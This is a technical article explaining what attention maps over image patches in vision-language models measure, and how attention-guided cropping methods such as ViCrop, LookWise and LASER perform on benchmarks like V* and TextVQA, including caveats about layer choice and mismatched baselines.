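# Attention over image patches in vision-language models: what it shows about where a model looked and what it recognised

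## What does an attention map over image patches record?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, such as a photograph of a street and the question "What colour is the sign?", and produces text in response. Papers also call these models multimodal large language models, and abbreviate the names to MLLMs, LMMs, LVLMs or VLMs. Most of them cut the image into a grid of small square patches and turn each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. While the model produces its answer, it mixes these vectors, using a weight for each one to set how much it contributes. An attention map shows these weights as a heatmap over the image.

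Researchers use attention maps to explain answers, to decide which patches a model can discard to save computation, and to choose the part of an image to crop and enlarge. Each use assumes that a patch's weight is a fair guide to what the model took from it. Whether that holds depends on what the weights measure.

### From pixels to the first word of the answer

This section uses LLaVA-1.5 as its example because the model's internals are open and much of the research on attention maps uses it. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds the model from a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to give an image and its matching caption similar vectors. It divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels square. Its 24 layers mix information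 among all the patches, and it produces one vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch.

The connector, a small two-layer network, converts each of these vectors to the length of the language model's word vectors, which is 5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. This produces one visual token per patch, in the original order, so we can match each token's attention weight to its place on the image.

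The language model, Vicuna, then receives a single sequence of fixed instructions, the 576 visual tokens, and the tokens of the question (a text token is a word or part of one). The sequence passes through 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version and 40 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Each layer updates every token's vector, called its hidden state, using information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary and picks one as the first answer token. It appends that token to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next.

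Language models of this type let a token gather information only from itself and the tokens before it. As Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) point out in *What's in the Image?*, the image comes before the question, so information flows from the image to the question and never back. At each layer, the visual tokens of a street photograph therefore have the same values whether the question is about the sign or the dog. Anything in the attention map that is specific to the question comes from the text tokens.

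### The attention formula

The gathering takes place in attention heads, several of which work in parallel within each layer. A head has its own learned matrices, and with them it computes three shorter vectors from each token's hidden state. The query belongs to the token that gathers. The key is what the head compares with that query. The value is the information that a token passes on. For token i gathering from token j:

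sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the score, which measures how well token i's query matches token j's key, and d is the dimension of the key vectors. The second line turns the scores into attention weights αᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 over all the tokens that token i may attend to. The third line adds up the values, each scaled by its weight, and a further matrix then maps the sum back into the hidden state. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the visual attention map as the weights αᵢⱼ in which i is a text token and j runs over the visual tokens, so the map does not include the values.

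Image and text tokens share a total attention weight of 1, so the weights on the image usually add up to much less than 1. When Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2-76B describe 80 photographs, the instruction tokens made up less than 5% of the sequence but received over 60% of the attention. A heatmap scaled to its own maximum hides this, because its brightest patch may have only one hundredth of the total weight.

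### The choices behind a heatmap

Every combination of text token, layer and head has its own attention map. Whoever makes a paper's figure picks some of these maps and averages them into a single heatmap, which doesn't correspond to anything inside the model.

The first choice is which token's query to use. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, use the position from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. They average the weights over heads, keep one map per layer, and crop images to the area of highest attention. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, use the last token of the input text, which may be only a full stop. They reason that this token contains information from the whole sentence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, read the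 weights for an object's name when the model writes it.

Maps that start from different tokens are not interchangeable, because information from the image can reach the answer indirectly, through other tokens. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked attention between groups of tokens in LLaVA-1.5-13b, nine layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Blocking attention from the last position to the image made little difference on most of their six question types. Blocking attention from the question tokens to the image lowered the probability by about 60% on average in the lowest layers, and by about another 21% around layer 10 on four of the six types. Visual information apparently reaches the last position mainly through the question tokens. If so, a map that starts from the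 last position shows the minor route.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found the direct route more important. They asked LLaVA-1.5 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" When they blocked the last position from attending to the object's patches and their immediate neighbours in all layers, the model kept 67% of its original performance. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because blocking all layers is harsher than blocking nine, and the model still kept most of its performance.

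The map also depends on the choice of layer. Wang and colleagues traced attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B over 500 photographs. When the model names an object, attention to the image is high in the first one or two layers, low from layer 3 to 19, dominant from 20 to 27, and low again to the end, so they average over layers 20 to 27. However, in the work on a few attention heads, the head that ranks first for locating objects in the same model is the 24th head of layer 14, which is among the layers where text dominates.

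Averaging over heads can hide a patch that only one head attends to. If one head in a layer of 32 gives a patch a weight of 0.5 and the other 31 give it nothing, the averaged map shows 0.016. Kang and colleagues report that the map averaged over layers and heads is sparse and noisy, while three well-chosen heads are enough to outline the object that a phrase describes. They chose the heads by two criteria that don't require knowing where the object is. A head had to devote enough of its attention to the image (a share of at least 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B), and the patches it attended to most had to form compact clusters.

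All this assumes that each visual token represents one place in the image. But BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL have connectors that condense the patches into a fixed number of tokens, each combining information from across the image. For these models, the cropping method multiplies the attention weights from answer to token by those from token to patch. In LLaVA-1.5, each token corresponds to one patch, but the encoder has already mixed information between patches.

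Neo and colleagues measured how far information about an object spreads from its own visual tokens. They replaced the object's tokens with an average token and counted how often LLaVA-1.5 stopped mentioning the object in its description. Replacing only the object's own tokens, about 13 per image, removed 33% of the correct mentions. Also replacing the ring of tokens around them, 33 in all, removed 72%, whereas replacing 40 random tokens removed 2%. Information about an object therefore stays near its own patches but extends into neighbouring ones, so a patch beside a sign that is bright on the attention map may well contain information about the sign.

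### The same map with different content

An attention map leaves out the value vectors, as a toy example shows. The example has one head, four patches and no text, and the query's scores against the four keys are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which sum to 12.11, and dividing each by the sum gives the weights in the table. Each value vector has two numbers, the first pushing the answer towards "red" and the second towards "blue". Only the value vector of patch 1 differs between the three cases.

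| Patch | Score | Weight | Value, case A | Value, case B | Value, case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.61 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.22 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Output | | | (0.61, 0.22) | (0, 0.83) | (0, 0.22) |

The heatmap is identical in all three cases, but the output favours red in case A and blue in case B. In case C the output favours blue weakly, entirely because of patch 2, and the brightest patch contributes nothing.

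Case C happens in real models. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) examined BERT, a text-only model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia, and measured both the weight each token receives and the length of the vector it passes on. Tokens that separate passages received very large weights but passed on very short vectors, so they contributed little. For these tokens, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, and lengths typically stayed within about a fifth of their average. Weight is therefore a tolerable guide to contribution for most tokens but a bad one for a few. Image patches include similar exceptions, which *See What You Are Told* calls visual attention sinks. A token with a small weight can also contribute a lot. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021),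 a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

The toy case changes a value without changing the key, which a researcher can do inside a model but not by editing a photograph. Key and value are both computed from the same hidden state, so painting the red sign blue changes both, and the attention weights usually change too. Weights in later layers also change, because their queries depend on what earlier layers gathered. These changes may be small, however, because a key is far shorter than the hidden state and has to leave out most of its information. For example, a head whose keys encode the presence of lettering in a patch, and whose values encode the letters themselves, would produce nearly the same map for two different words.

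Wang and colleagues have evidence of something similar in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They compared objects the model named correctly with objects it made up, and found no systematic difference in how much attention the image received in layers 20 to 27. They also applied the logit lens, a technique that runs an intermediate vector through the model's output stage to see which word it is closest to. When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", the most attended patches decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it invented a mobile phone, the attended patch showed a blur on the ground and did not decode to a phone.

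The logit lens is an insensitive test, though. Neo and colleagues found that only 23.7% of an object's patches decoded to the right word, even with large objects and in the best layer for each image, so a failure to decode is weak evidence that the content is missing. The finding of equal attention is firmer than the decoding result, but it concerns the total attention over the image, not how that attention is distributed over patches.

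### Locating, encoding and using

A model must complete three steps to answer correctly from a detail in the image. The first is localisation, in which some text token gives high weight to the evidence region, the part of the image that a person has marked as containing what the question needs. Comparing an attention map with the marked region can test this step directly.

The second step is encoding, in which the vectors from that region must hold enough detail to identify what is there. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a square photograph from 3,000 pixels wide to 336, so each patch covers a 125-by-125-pixel area of the original, and lettering 20 pixels high ends up about 2 pixels high. Attention inside the language model cannot restore detail lost in resizing. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues show BLIP-2 reading the word "moma" on a sign as "ama", which suggests that the model attended to the right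 place but encoded too little detail. Testing this step requires reading the vectors themselves, with the logit lens or with a probe, a small classifier trained to extract a property from them.

The third step is using the content to produce the answer. The vectors may contain the content without it deciding the answer, because a language prior, an expectation the model learned from its training data, outweighs it. The test is to change the image or the vectors and see whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues masked the patches that LLaVA-1.5-7B had attended to while naming an object that wasn't in the image, and the object disappeared from the answer in about two-thirds of cases. In the rest, attention moved to other patches and the model still named the object. Those patches could decode to things that were in the picture, yet the model still reported a microwave in a kitchen that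 had none.

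## How is an attention map turned into a crop, and how much does the crop help?

If a model attends to the right part of an image but the resized image has too little detail there, a close-up crop of that part may be enough to correct the answer. ViCrop, which Zhang and colleagues propose in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, gives the model this crop along with the whole image and requires no further training.

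### ViCrop step by step

For LLaVA-1.5, the method works as follows.

1. The model processes the image and the question. The program records the attention weights from the position that predicts the first answer token to the 576 visual tokens, and averages them over the heads of layer 14.
2. The model processes the same image with the instruction "Write a general description of the image." The program records the same weights.
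3. The program divides the first map by the second, patch by patch. The result is relative attention.
4. It slides square windows of six sizes over this map and finds the position with the highest total for each size.
5. Of these six windows, it picks the one that stands out most from its neighbours.
6. It cuts this window out of the original image, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and encodes it. The 576 new visual tokens join the original 576 in the input, and the model answers the question.

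Dividing the weights corrects for patches that draw a lot of attention whatever the question. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.040 for the question and 0.050 for the generic instruction, and another has 0.012 and 0.002. The first patch is more than three times as bright as the second on the original map, but after the division it scores 0.040 / 0.050 = 0.8 and the second scores 0.012 / 0.002 = 6. A score of 1 means that the question made no difference to the patch's weight.

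A ratio has drawbacks too. A patch with weights of 0.0006 and 0.0001 also scores 6, although the model hardly attended to it under either prompt. If the question is about the most prominent object, the generic instruction probably draws attention to that object as well, which lowers its score. This second problem matters less for the small details the method is meant for.

These relative attention scores for a grid of 25 patches illustrate how the window is chosen. The top left patch has a score of 0.8, and the patch at C2 has a score of 6.

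| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The example needs only three window sizes. For each size, the program finds the position with the highest sum, then moves the window one patch left, right, up and down from that position and averages the four resulting sums.

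| Window | Best position | Sum inside | Average of the four neighbours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | C2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 by 2 | C2 to D3 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 by 3 | B2 to D4 | 26 | 21.5 | 4.5 |

The 2 by 2 window has the largest difference, so it becomes the crop. Choosing by the sum alone would favour large windows, since every extra patch adds to the sum. The difference is small for windows much smaller or much larger than the object, because after one step a small window still lies on the object and a large one still contains it.

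In the real method, the window sizes run from 1 to 2 times the model's input resolution, which for LLaVA-1.5 means 336 to 672 pixels of the original image. The smallest crop therefore keeps its original resolution, while the whole image is shrunk to fit the model's input. In a photograph 954 pixels wide, the average width in the TextVQA benchmark, an object appears about 2.8 times as wide in the smallest crop as in the first view. The average image in GQA, a benchmark of general questions about everyday scenes, is only 578 by 482 pixels, so even the smallest window covers about 40% of the picture.

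### Gradient weighting and large images

A second variant of ViCrop does without the generic instruction. It takes the log probability of the most likely first answer token and computes its gradient with respect to every attention weight, which shows how much the log probability would change if that weight rose slightly. Each attention weight α then becomes

α̃ = α · max(0, ∂ log p / ∂α)

The program keeps an attention weight only if increasing it would make the model more confident in its own first choice of token, and sets all other weights to zero. If that choice is wrong, the map favours the patches that support the wrong answer. A third variant uses gradients with respect to the pixels instead of attention. These gradients can be high in areas of uniform colour, such as a blue sky, so the program filters out areas without edges.

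Very large photographs need an extra step, because the object the question asks about may disappear when the image is resized. The program divides the image into blocks smaller than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, computes a map for each block, joins the maps and then searches for the best window as before. Zhang and colleagues use this step only on V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small objects in crowded scenes. Its images average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, and an image of that size needs six blocks.

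### What the crop adds in LLaVA-1.5

The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's percent accuracy on six of the seven benchmarks in the ViCrop paper. POPE questions are about whether an object is in the picture, DocVQA questions are about scanned documents, and AOKVQA questions require general knowledge.

| Benchmark | No crop | Relative attention | Gradient-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 47.80 | 55.17 | 56.06 |
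| V* | 42.41 | 62.30 | 57.07 |
| POPE | 85.27 | 87.25 | 87.03 |
| DocVQA | 15.97 | 19.63 | 19.84 |
| AOKVQA | 59.01 | 60.66 | 59.94 |
| GQA | 60.48 | 60.97 | 60.98 |

Cropping helps a lot when the answer depends on small details, and only slightly otherwise. It doesn't seem to hurt performance on general questions, probably because the model still receives the whole image.

On V*, the model answers 81 of 191 questions correctly without a crop, 91 (47.64%) with an ordinary relative-attention crop, and 119 when the program searches block by block. Most of the gain therefore depends on showing the model enlarged pieces of the photograph before choosing the crop, so it is not evidence that LLaVA-1.5 could locate these objects in the image as it normally receives it. The TextVQA gain is better evidence that an ordinary attention map can guide a crop, because it does not rely on the block-by-block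 search.

With relative attention, the older InstructBLIP improves from 33.48 to 45.44 on TextVQA. On V*, the block-by-block step improves its results with relative attention (38.74 to 42.41) but worsens them with gradient-weighted attention (42.41 to 37.70), so the step doesn't reliably help every model and map. LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6), the successor to LLaVA-1.5, processes images at higher resolution and gains less, improving from 65.17 to 68.65 on TextVQA and from 58.11 to 61.78 on V*.

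Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the crop with separate vision models, and all scored lower than relative attention with LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA. One method repeatedly trims the image, using CLIP to keep the piece that best matches the question. The other two take candidate areas from the object detector YOLO or the segmentation model SAM and use CLIP to choose among them. The three methods scored between 48.55 and 49.42, against 55.17 with relative attention. CLIP may be poor at locating the answer to a question because it was trained on captions.

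On an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, finding the crop for LLaVA-1.5 takes 1.16 seconds with relative attention and 0.89 seconds with gradient weighting. The paper compares the time for relative attention to generating five answer tokens, but at its own figure of 0.17 seconds per token for LLaVA-1.5, it is about seven tokens. This time doesn't depend on the length of the answer, because the method uses only the first answer position. Searching block by block takes longer because every block needs its own map.

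Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that cropping helps little with questions about counting and about relations between objects, which they attribute to using a single crop. A crop that fits tightly around one cyclist doesn't help count the cyclists in a street, and one large enough to include them all enlarges them less.

### Several regions instead of one

Gröpl, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, address the single-crop problem and also replace attention with a different signal. They start from the entropy of the model's prediction for the first answer token:

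H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and H is high when the model is unsure. Two equally likely words give 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. The score of visual token j is the length of the gradient of H with respect to that token's vector eⱼ, as the language model receives it:

sⱼ = ‖∂H / ∂eⱼ‖

A high score means that a small change to the token would greatly raise or lower the model's uncertainty. The program smooths the map, keeps the patches that score above a threshold based on the distribution of the scores, and groups adjacent patches into regions. It ranks the regions by their total score and crops the top two. It then repeats the procedure on the crops, zooming in further as long as the highlighted area keeps becoming more concentrated.

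In their tests on LLaVA-1.6, adding a second region improves accuracy on both V* and DocVQA. On V*, accuracy rises from 57.59 without a crop to 69.63 with one region and 73.30 with two. On DocVQA, one region lowers it from 64.94 to 61.25, and two bring it back to 65.07. This fits the idea that document questions often need information from several places, although the second crop does little more than recover the accuracy lost with the first. General questions don't always benefit from cropping either. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, accuracy on GQA falls from 61.01 to 59.49. The full procedure takes about three seconds per question on each of the four models tested.

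Uncertainty may not be what makes this map work. When Gröpl and colleagues used the log probability of the most likely token instead of entropy, LLaVA-1.6 scored 73.29 on V*, practically the same as with entropy. *InCue* (Wu, Yu and Latecki, 2026) replaced the entropy with a random combination of the model's output scores, which has no connection with the answer, and the resulting maps selected crops about as well. Finding a rough location apparently doesn't require a signal specific to the answer.

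*FOCUS* (2025) maps how relevant each area of the image is to the object in the question, using internal vectors from many layers (14 to 32 in LLaVA-1.5) instead of the attention of one layer. On V* and two other benchmarks of fine detail, the paper reports that FOCUS is more accurate than other cropping methods for the same number of forward passes (complete runs of the model), with both LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Part of the V* comparison is uneven because the model gives free-form answers in FOCUS, while SEAL and ZoomEye use a different answering procedure.

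*HiDe* (2025) gives the model a compact image that preserves the layout of the original as the additional view, instead of an ordinary rectangular crop. In principle this suits questions about relations, because two distant objects can appear close up while the one on the left stays on the left.

### Cropping only when the model is unsure

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LookWise*, question the assumption that every image needs a crop. In one of their examples, a model is asked what is prohibited when driving on the street and correctly answers "speeding". After a crop enlarges a sign reading "SLOW DOWN", the model changes its answer to "slow down", which is what drivers should do. The sign is relevant to the question, so the error isn't simply a failure to find the right place. The crop makes the sign's text so prominent that the model repeats it instead of answering the question.

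In a second example, the question is what brown powder someone has sprinkled on a drink. The model answers "cocoa" from the whole image and again after an accurate crop, so the crop only adds time. *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023), an earlier paper by the ViCrop team, noted that an incorrect crop could mislead a model that had been right without it.

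LookWise therefore has the model answer from the whole image first, then averages the answer's token probabilities to get a confidence. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 has a confidence of 0.8. If the confidence reaches a threshold, LookWise keeps the answer. Otherwise, it looks for a crop.

It also changes the search. The model first extracts the objects to look for from the question, such as the red sign in "What kind of animal is on the red sign?" It then receives the prompt "where is the red sign", and the program reads the attention from the words naming the object to the image. When the question names two objects, each gets its own box, and the crop covers both. In one example with a steel ladder and a wagon, ViCrop's map highlights only the ladder, while the new procedure finds both.

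LookWise also chooses its window differently, dividing the difference between a window and its neighbours by the window's area. In the 25-patch grid above, this would give 3 for the single patch, 2 for the 2 by 2 window and 0.5 for the largest window, so LookWise would choose the single patch. The rule favours tight crops, and Shen and colleagues concede that these can cut away context needed to answer a question about distant objects.

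With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, most of the improvement comes from the better search. On V*, the model scores 75.90 both without a crop and with ViCrop. Searching for the named objects and always cropping raises this to 85.86. Cropping only when confidence is low raises it to 86.38, a gain of one more question out of 191. This also lengthened the run from 64 to 78 minutes, because the model still cropped for 77% of the questions and had to answer those twice.

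The confidence test is more useful on AOKVQA, where the whole image usually suffices. There the model cropped for only 32% of the questions, and the run took under 13 minutes instead of 26. Accuracy was 71.44 without crops, 71.96 when cropping always and 73.10 when cropping selectively. But the 73.10 came from the best of three thresholds compared on AOKVQA itself, and other thresholds between 0.80 and 0.98 gave 72.05 to 72.40, so the accuracy gain is less certain than the time saving.

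ZoomEye finds small objects more accurately than these methods. It splits an image into smaller and smaller parts and has the model examine them one by one. In the same comparison, it scores 83.25 on V* with LLaVA-1.5, against 62.80 for LookWise, but it takes about four times as long on the largest images. Attention maps are appealing because they give a usable location quickly.

### Do the gains hold up on a newer model?

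Results from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model and benchmark. Without a crop, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 42.41 on V* in the ViCrop paper, 46.07 in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* and 48.68 in *LookWise*. When Shen and colleagues ran ViCrop's official code, it scored 56.02 rather than the published 62.30. They therefore measured a gain of 7 points over their own baseline, while the ViCrop paper reported almost 20.

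Mixing baselines can make a gain look like a loss. Gröpl and colleagues write that ViCrop lowers performance on DocVQA, and for LLaVA-1.5 they list 22.32 without a crop and 19.63 with ViCrop. The ViCrop paper also reports 19.63 with the crop, but its baseline was 15.97, so there the crop helped. The two papers also use different scoring rules for DocVQA. For LLaVA-1.6, Gröpl and colleagues report a fall from 64.94 to 51.42. The ViCrop paper has no corresponding figures, and this fall is better evidence of a real problem with documents. The V* figure they give for ViCrop on LLaVA-1.5, 47.64, is the result without the block-by-block step.

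Wu and colleagues avoided these mismatches by rerunning several methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same prompts and the same way of reading the answer. They have a competing method, which adjusts the visual tokens so that the model attends more to the likely evidence region, and they also use their own map to choose crops. They limited the whole image to 576 visual tokens and each crop to another 576. They tested on V*, HR-Bench 4K and the perception questions of MME-RealWorld-Lite, which all ask about small parts of large images.

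| Method | V* | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No crop | 61.3 | 53.7 |
| ViCrop, official setting | 62.8 | 54.7 |
| HiDe, default setting | 69.1 | 61.5 |
| Entropy-Gradient Grounding, best crop rule | 72.8 | 65.2 |
| ViCrop, tuned | 75.9 | 66.8 |
| InCue's crop, best crop rule | 76.4 | 67.7 |

ViCrop adds only one point on average with its official setting and thirteen with a tuned one. ViCrop's code has no complete setting for this model, so for the official version Wu and colleagues took the layer it specifies for the 3-billion-parameter model and scaled it to the depth of the larger one, which gave layer 17. For the tuned version, they tried between 29 and 42 combinations of layer and crop size on each benchmark and reported the best, which means they chose the setting using the test questions. On V*, which has 191 questions, such a search can gain a few points by luck,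 but luck is unlikely to explain the thirteen-point gap between the two versions.

The choice of layer explains most of the difference. Layer 19 was the best on all three benchmarks. With the same crop rule, moving from layer 17 to layer 19 raised the average from 55.9 to 65.1. The crop contained everything it needed to on 19% of the V* questions with layer 17 and on 63% with layer 19. Someone who applies ViCrop to a new model without checking the layer may conclude that the method doesn't work.

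InCue's own crop beats tuned ViCrop by only 0.9 points, and the InCue paper chose the settings for both. HiDe ran only in its default setting, so its rank in the table may be too low.

The 576-token limit also puts the model without a crop at a disadvantage, because Qwen2.5-VL can take up to 16,384 tokens per image. Without a crop, it averages 60.4 with 2,048 tokens and 67.8 with the full allowance. Tuned ViCrop averages 66.8 with at most 1,152 tokens, so a good crop adds few tokens and nearly makes up for the lower resolution of the whole image.

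Much of this advantage disappears when the model receives the whole image at its native resolution. On V*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 79.1 without a crop and 78.0 with ViCrop. The gap is two questions, and Wu and colleagues don't state which ViCrop setting they used, so the safest reading is that the crop made no difference. The crop chosen using their own map reaches 84.3, and HiDe reaches 91.6, or 24 more correct answers than without a crop. The model already has the photograph at full resolution, so HiDe's compact image must help in some way other than restoring pixels lost in resizing.

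## How reliably does attention find the region a question is about?

Accuracy gains from cropping are only indirect evidence that attention finds the right region, because a model may answer correctly with a bad crop or wrongly with a good one. A direct test compares the attention map with the region needed to answer the question. The match can be scored in several ways, and the choice can greatly change how accurate the same map appears.

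### Five scores for one map

Suppose an image has 576 patches, the evidence region covers six of them, and we rescale the attention weights on the image to sum to 1. Each of the six patches has a weight of 0.01, twenty patches elsewhere have 0.02 each, and the other 550 have about 0.001 each.

| Measure | What it measures | This map | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share inside the box | Attention inside the box as a part of all attention on the image | 6% | 1% |
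| Attention ratio | Attention inside the box divided by the average for boxes of the same size | about 5.8 | 1 |
| Patch-level AUROC | Probability that a random patch inside the box outweighs a random patch outside | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| Average precision (AP) | How few wrong patches rank above the right ones | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Pointing accuracy | Whether the brightest patch is inside the box | miss | 1% |

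The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is high here because each patch in the box gets more attention than 550 of the 570 patches outside it. Average precision (AP) is low because any threshold that includes all six patches in the box also includes at least 20 outside it, so precision is at most 6 / 26 = 0.23.

Despite the ratio of 5.8, 94% of the attention lies outside the box. Patches outside the box receive less attention on average than those inside, but there are many more of them.

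Whether a crop would find the region depends on where the twenty brighter patches are, which none of these scores measures. If they are scattered, the attention in a six-patch window around one of them totals about 0.025, against 0.06 for the evidence region, so a window search picks the right place. If they are side by side, the attention in a window over six of them totals 0.12, and the crop misses the evidence region.

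Real maps can also favour the right region while most of the attention falls elsewhere. In *InCue*, Wu and colleagues measured the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on V*, averaged over layers 15 to 26, with at most 576 visual tokens per image. On average, 2.4% of the attention on the image fell inside the marked boxes. The objects are so small that a uniform map would put only 0.17% there, so the ratio of the two is about 14.

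The same maps are still useful for cropping. Wu and colleagues searched each image for the window with the most attention, where the window was half as wide and half as high as the image. It contained the centres of all the marked boxes for 78.5% of the questions, against 28.2% for a random window. When the model could use up to 16,384 tokens per image, the figure rose to 90.1%, although still only 4.8% of the attention fell inside the boxes.

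### The test on TextVQA

The best-known evidence that models attend to the right place comes from the ViCrop paper. Zhang and colleagues computed the attention ratio for BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5 on the TextVQA validation set, using the box around the text that answers each question. The average ratio was significantly above 1 in most layers of all four models, and it was similar for questions the models answered correctly and incorrectly. They conclude that the models mainly have trouble perceiving small details rather than locating them.

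The paper mentions Markov's inequality, which limits how many boxes in a single image can get as much attention as the evidence region. If that region gets r times the average attention, at most 1/r of the boxes of that size can get as much. The limit is 17% of boxes at a ratio of 5.8 and two-thirds at a ratio of 1.5.

An average ratio above 1 doesn't show that the model attended to the right region more than to an average box in every image. If one image has a ratio of 11 and nine have 0.9, the average is about 1.9, even though the ratio is below 1 in nine of the ten images. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this out, because it describes the uncertainty of the average, not the spread between images. For the same reason, similar averages for right and wrong answers don't show that the model located the text in every question it got wrong.

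Small boxes can also dominate the average, because the ratio can reach about 200 for a box that covers 0.5% of the image but only about 2 for one that covers half. In TextVQA, 773 of the 4,370 boxes cover less than 0.5% of the image, an area smaller than three of LLaVA-1.5's patches.

Zhang and colleagues also computed the ratio from relative attention, not from the original weights. A ratio of 2 therefore means that, compared with the generic instruction, the question raised attention to the box by twice as much as it did for an average box. It doesn't mean that the box received twice the usual attention.

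The comparison with average boxes is also easy to pass. Most boxes in a street photograph contain no lettering, so a model that attended to every sign would get a ratio above 1 without picking out the right one. Dividing by the map for the generic instruction corrects for this only if that instruction also draws attention to the signs. A stricter test would compare attention on the right sign with attention on the other signs.

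### Which layer, and which heads?

Whether attention finds the region can depend on which layer is used. Wu and colleagues compared layers 17 and 19 for ViCrop on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The half-size window contained the target for 48.7% of V* questions with layer 17 and 78.0% with layer 19. With a window one-eighth as wide and high as the image, the figures were 7.3% and 49.2%. These lower figures understate how well attention finds objects, because 76 of the 191 questions are about the spatial relation between objects, and a window that small will rarely contain two.

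Averaging attention over layers may be safer than using a single untested layer. The 78.5% in the earlier V* test came from averaging twelve layers, which Wu and colleagues chose by a fixed rule without tuning, and it matches the result from the best single layer.

The ViCrop paper also found little need to pick a layer on TextVQA. Averaging relative attention over all layers, instead of using one selected layer (14 in LLaVA-1.5, 15 in InstructBLIP), raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 55.17 to 55.45 and lowered InstructBLIP's from 45.44 to 44.40. The paper's text mentions a drop of about 3.5 points for the gradient-weighted variant, but its table shows changes of less than one point.

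Even a well-chosen layer isn't best for every image. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConFoThinking* on VisCoT, a dataset with marked evidence regions. For each sample, they divided the average attention inside the marked box by the average over the whole image and recorded the layer where this ratio was highest.

| Model | Most common best layer | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22 | 19.3% |
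| Qwen3-VL-4B | 22 | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 25.9% |

The ratio peaks at layer 22 in 19.3% of samples. This is far more than the 3% expected if peaks were spread evenly across Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers, but about four out of five samples peak elsewhere. Layer 22 may still work well on some of those samples. For example, if layer 23 has a ratio of 9.1 and layer 22 has 9.0, the peak is at layer 23, but either layer would give a good crop. The test shows that the peak layer varies between samples, but it doesn't measure how much this harms localisation.

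ConFoThinking trained the models to concentrate their attention on the marked region in one fixed layer. After training, attention in Qwen3-VL-8B peaked at layer 22 for 63.7% of the samples. Adding this training objective raised accuracy on V* from 88.0 to 92.1 with Qwen3-VL-8B and from 81.2 to 86.9 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These gains do not measure what an ordinary attention map can do, because a separate detector, trained to turn the heatmaps into boxes, chose the crops.

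How well attention finds the target also depends on which text the attention comes from. In most layers of the original Qwen3-VL-8B, attention from a short description of what to look for was more concentrated on the target than attention from the question. But GPT-5 wrote these descriptions after seeing the image, so they may contain clues that the question lacks. In the trained model, which writes its own descriptions, accuracy on V* was 92.1 with attention from the description, 89.0 from the question and 84.3 from all the generated text.

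### Choosing the layer for each question

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Cropping*, propose LASER, a method that selects a layer for each question without further training. The program runs the model on the image with the question and again with the question removed. For each head, it subtracts the second attention map from the first and sets negative values to zero:

cⱼ = max(0, αⱼ(with question) − αⱼ(without question))

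Contrastive attention subtracts one attention weight from another. Unlike division, subtraction doesn't make tiny weights look important. If one patch's weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.0006 and another's rises from 0.002 to 0.012, the differences are 0.0005 and 0.010, so the second patch counts twenty times as much. Division would give both patches the same score of 6.

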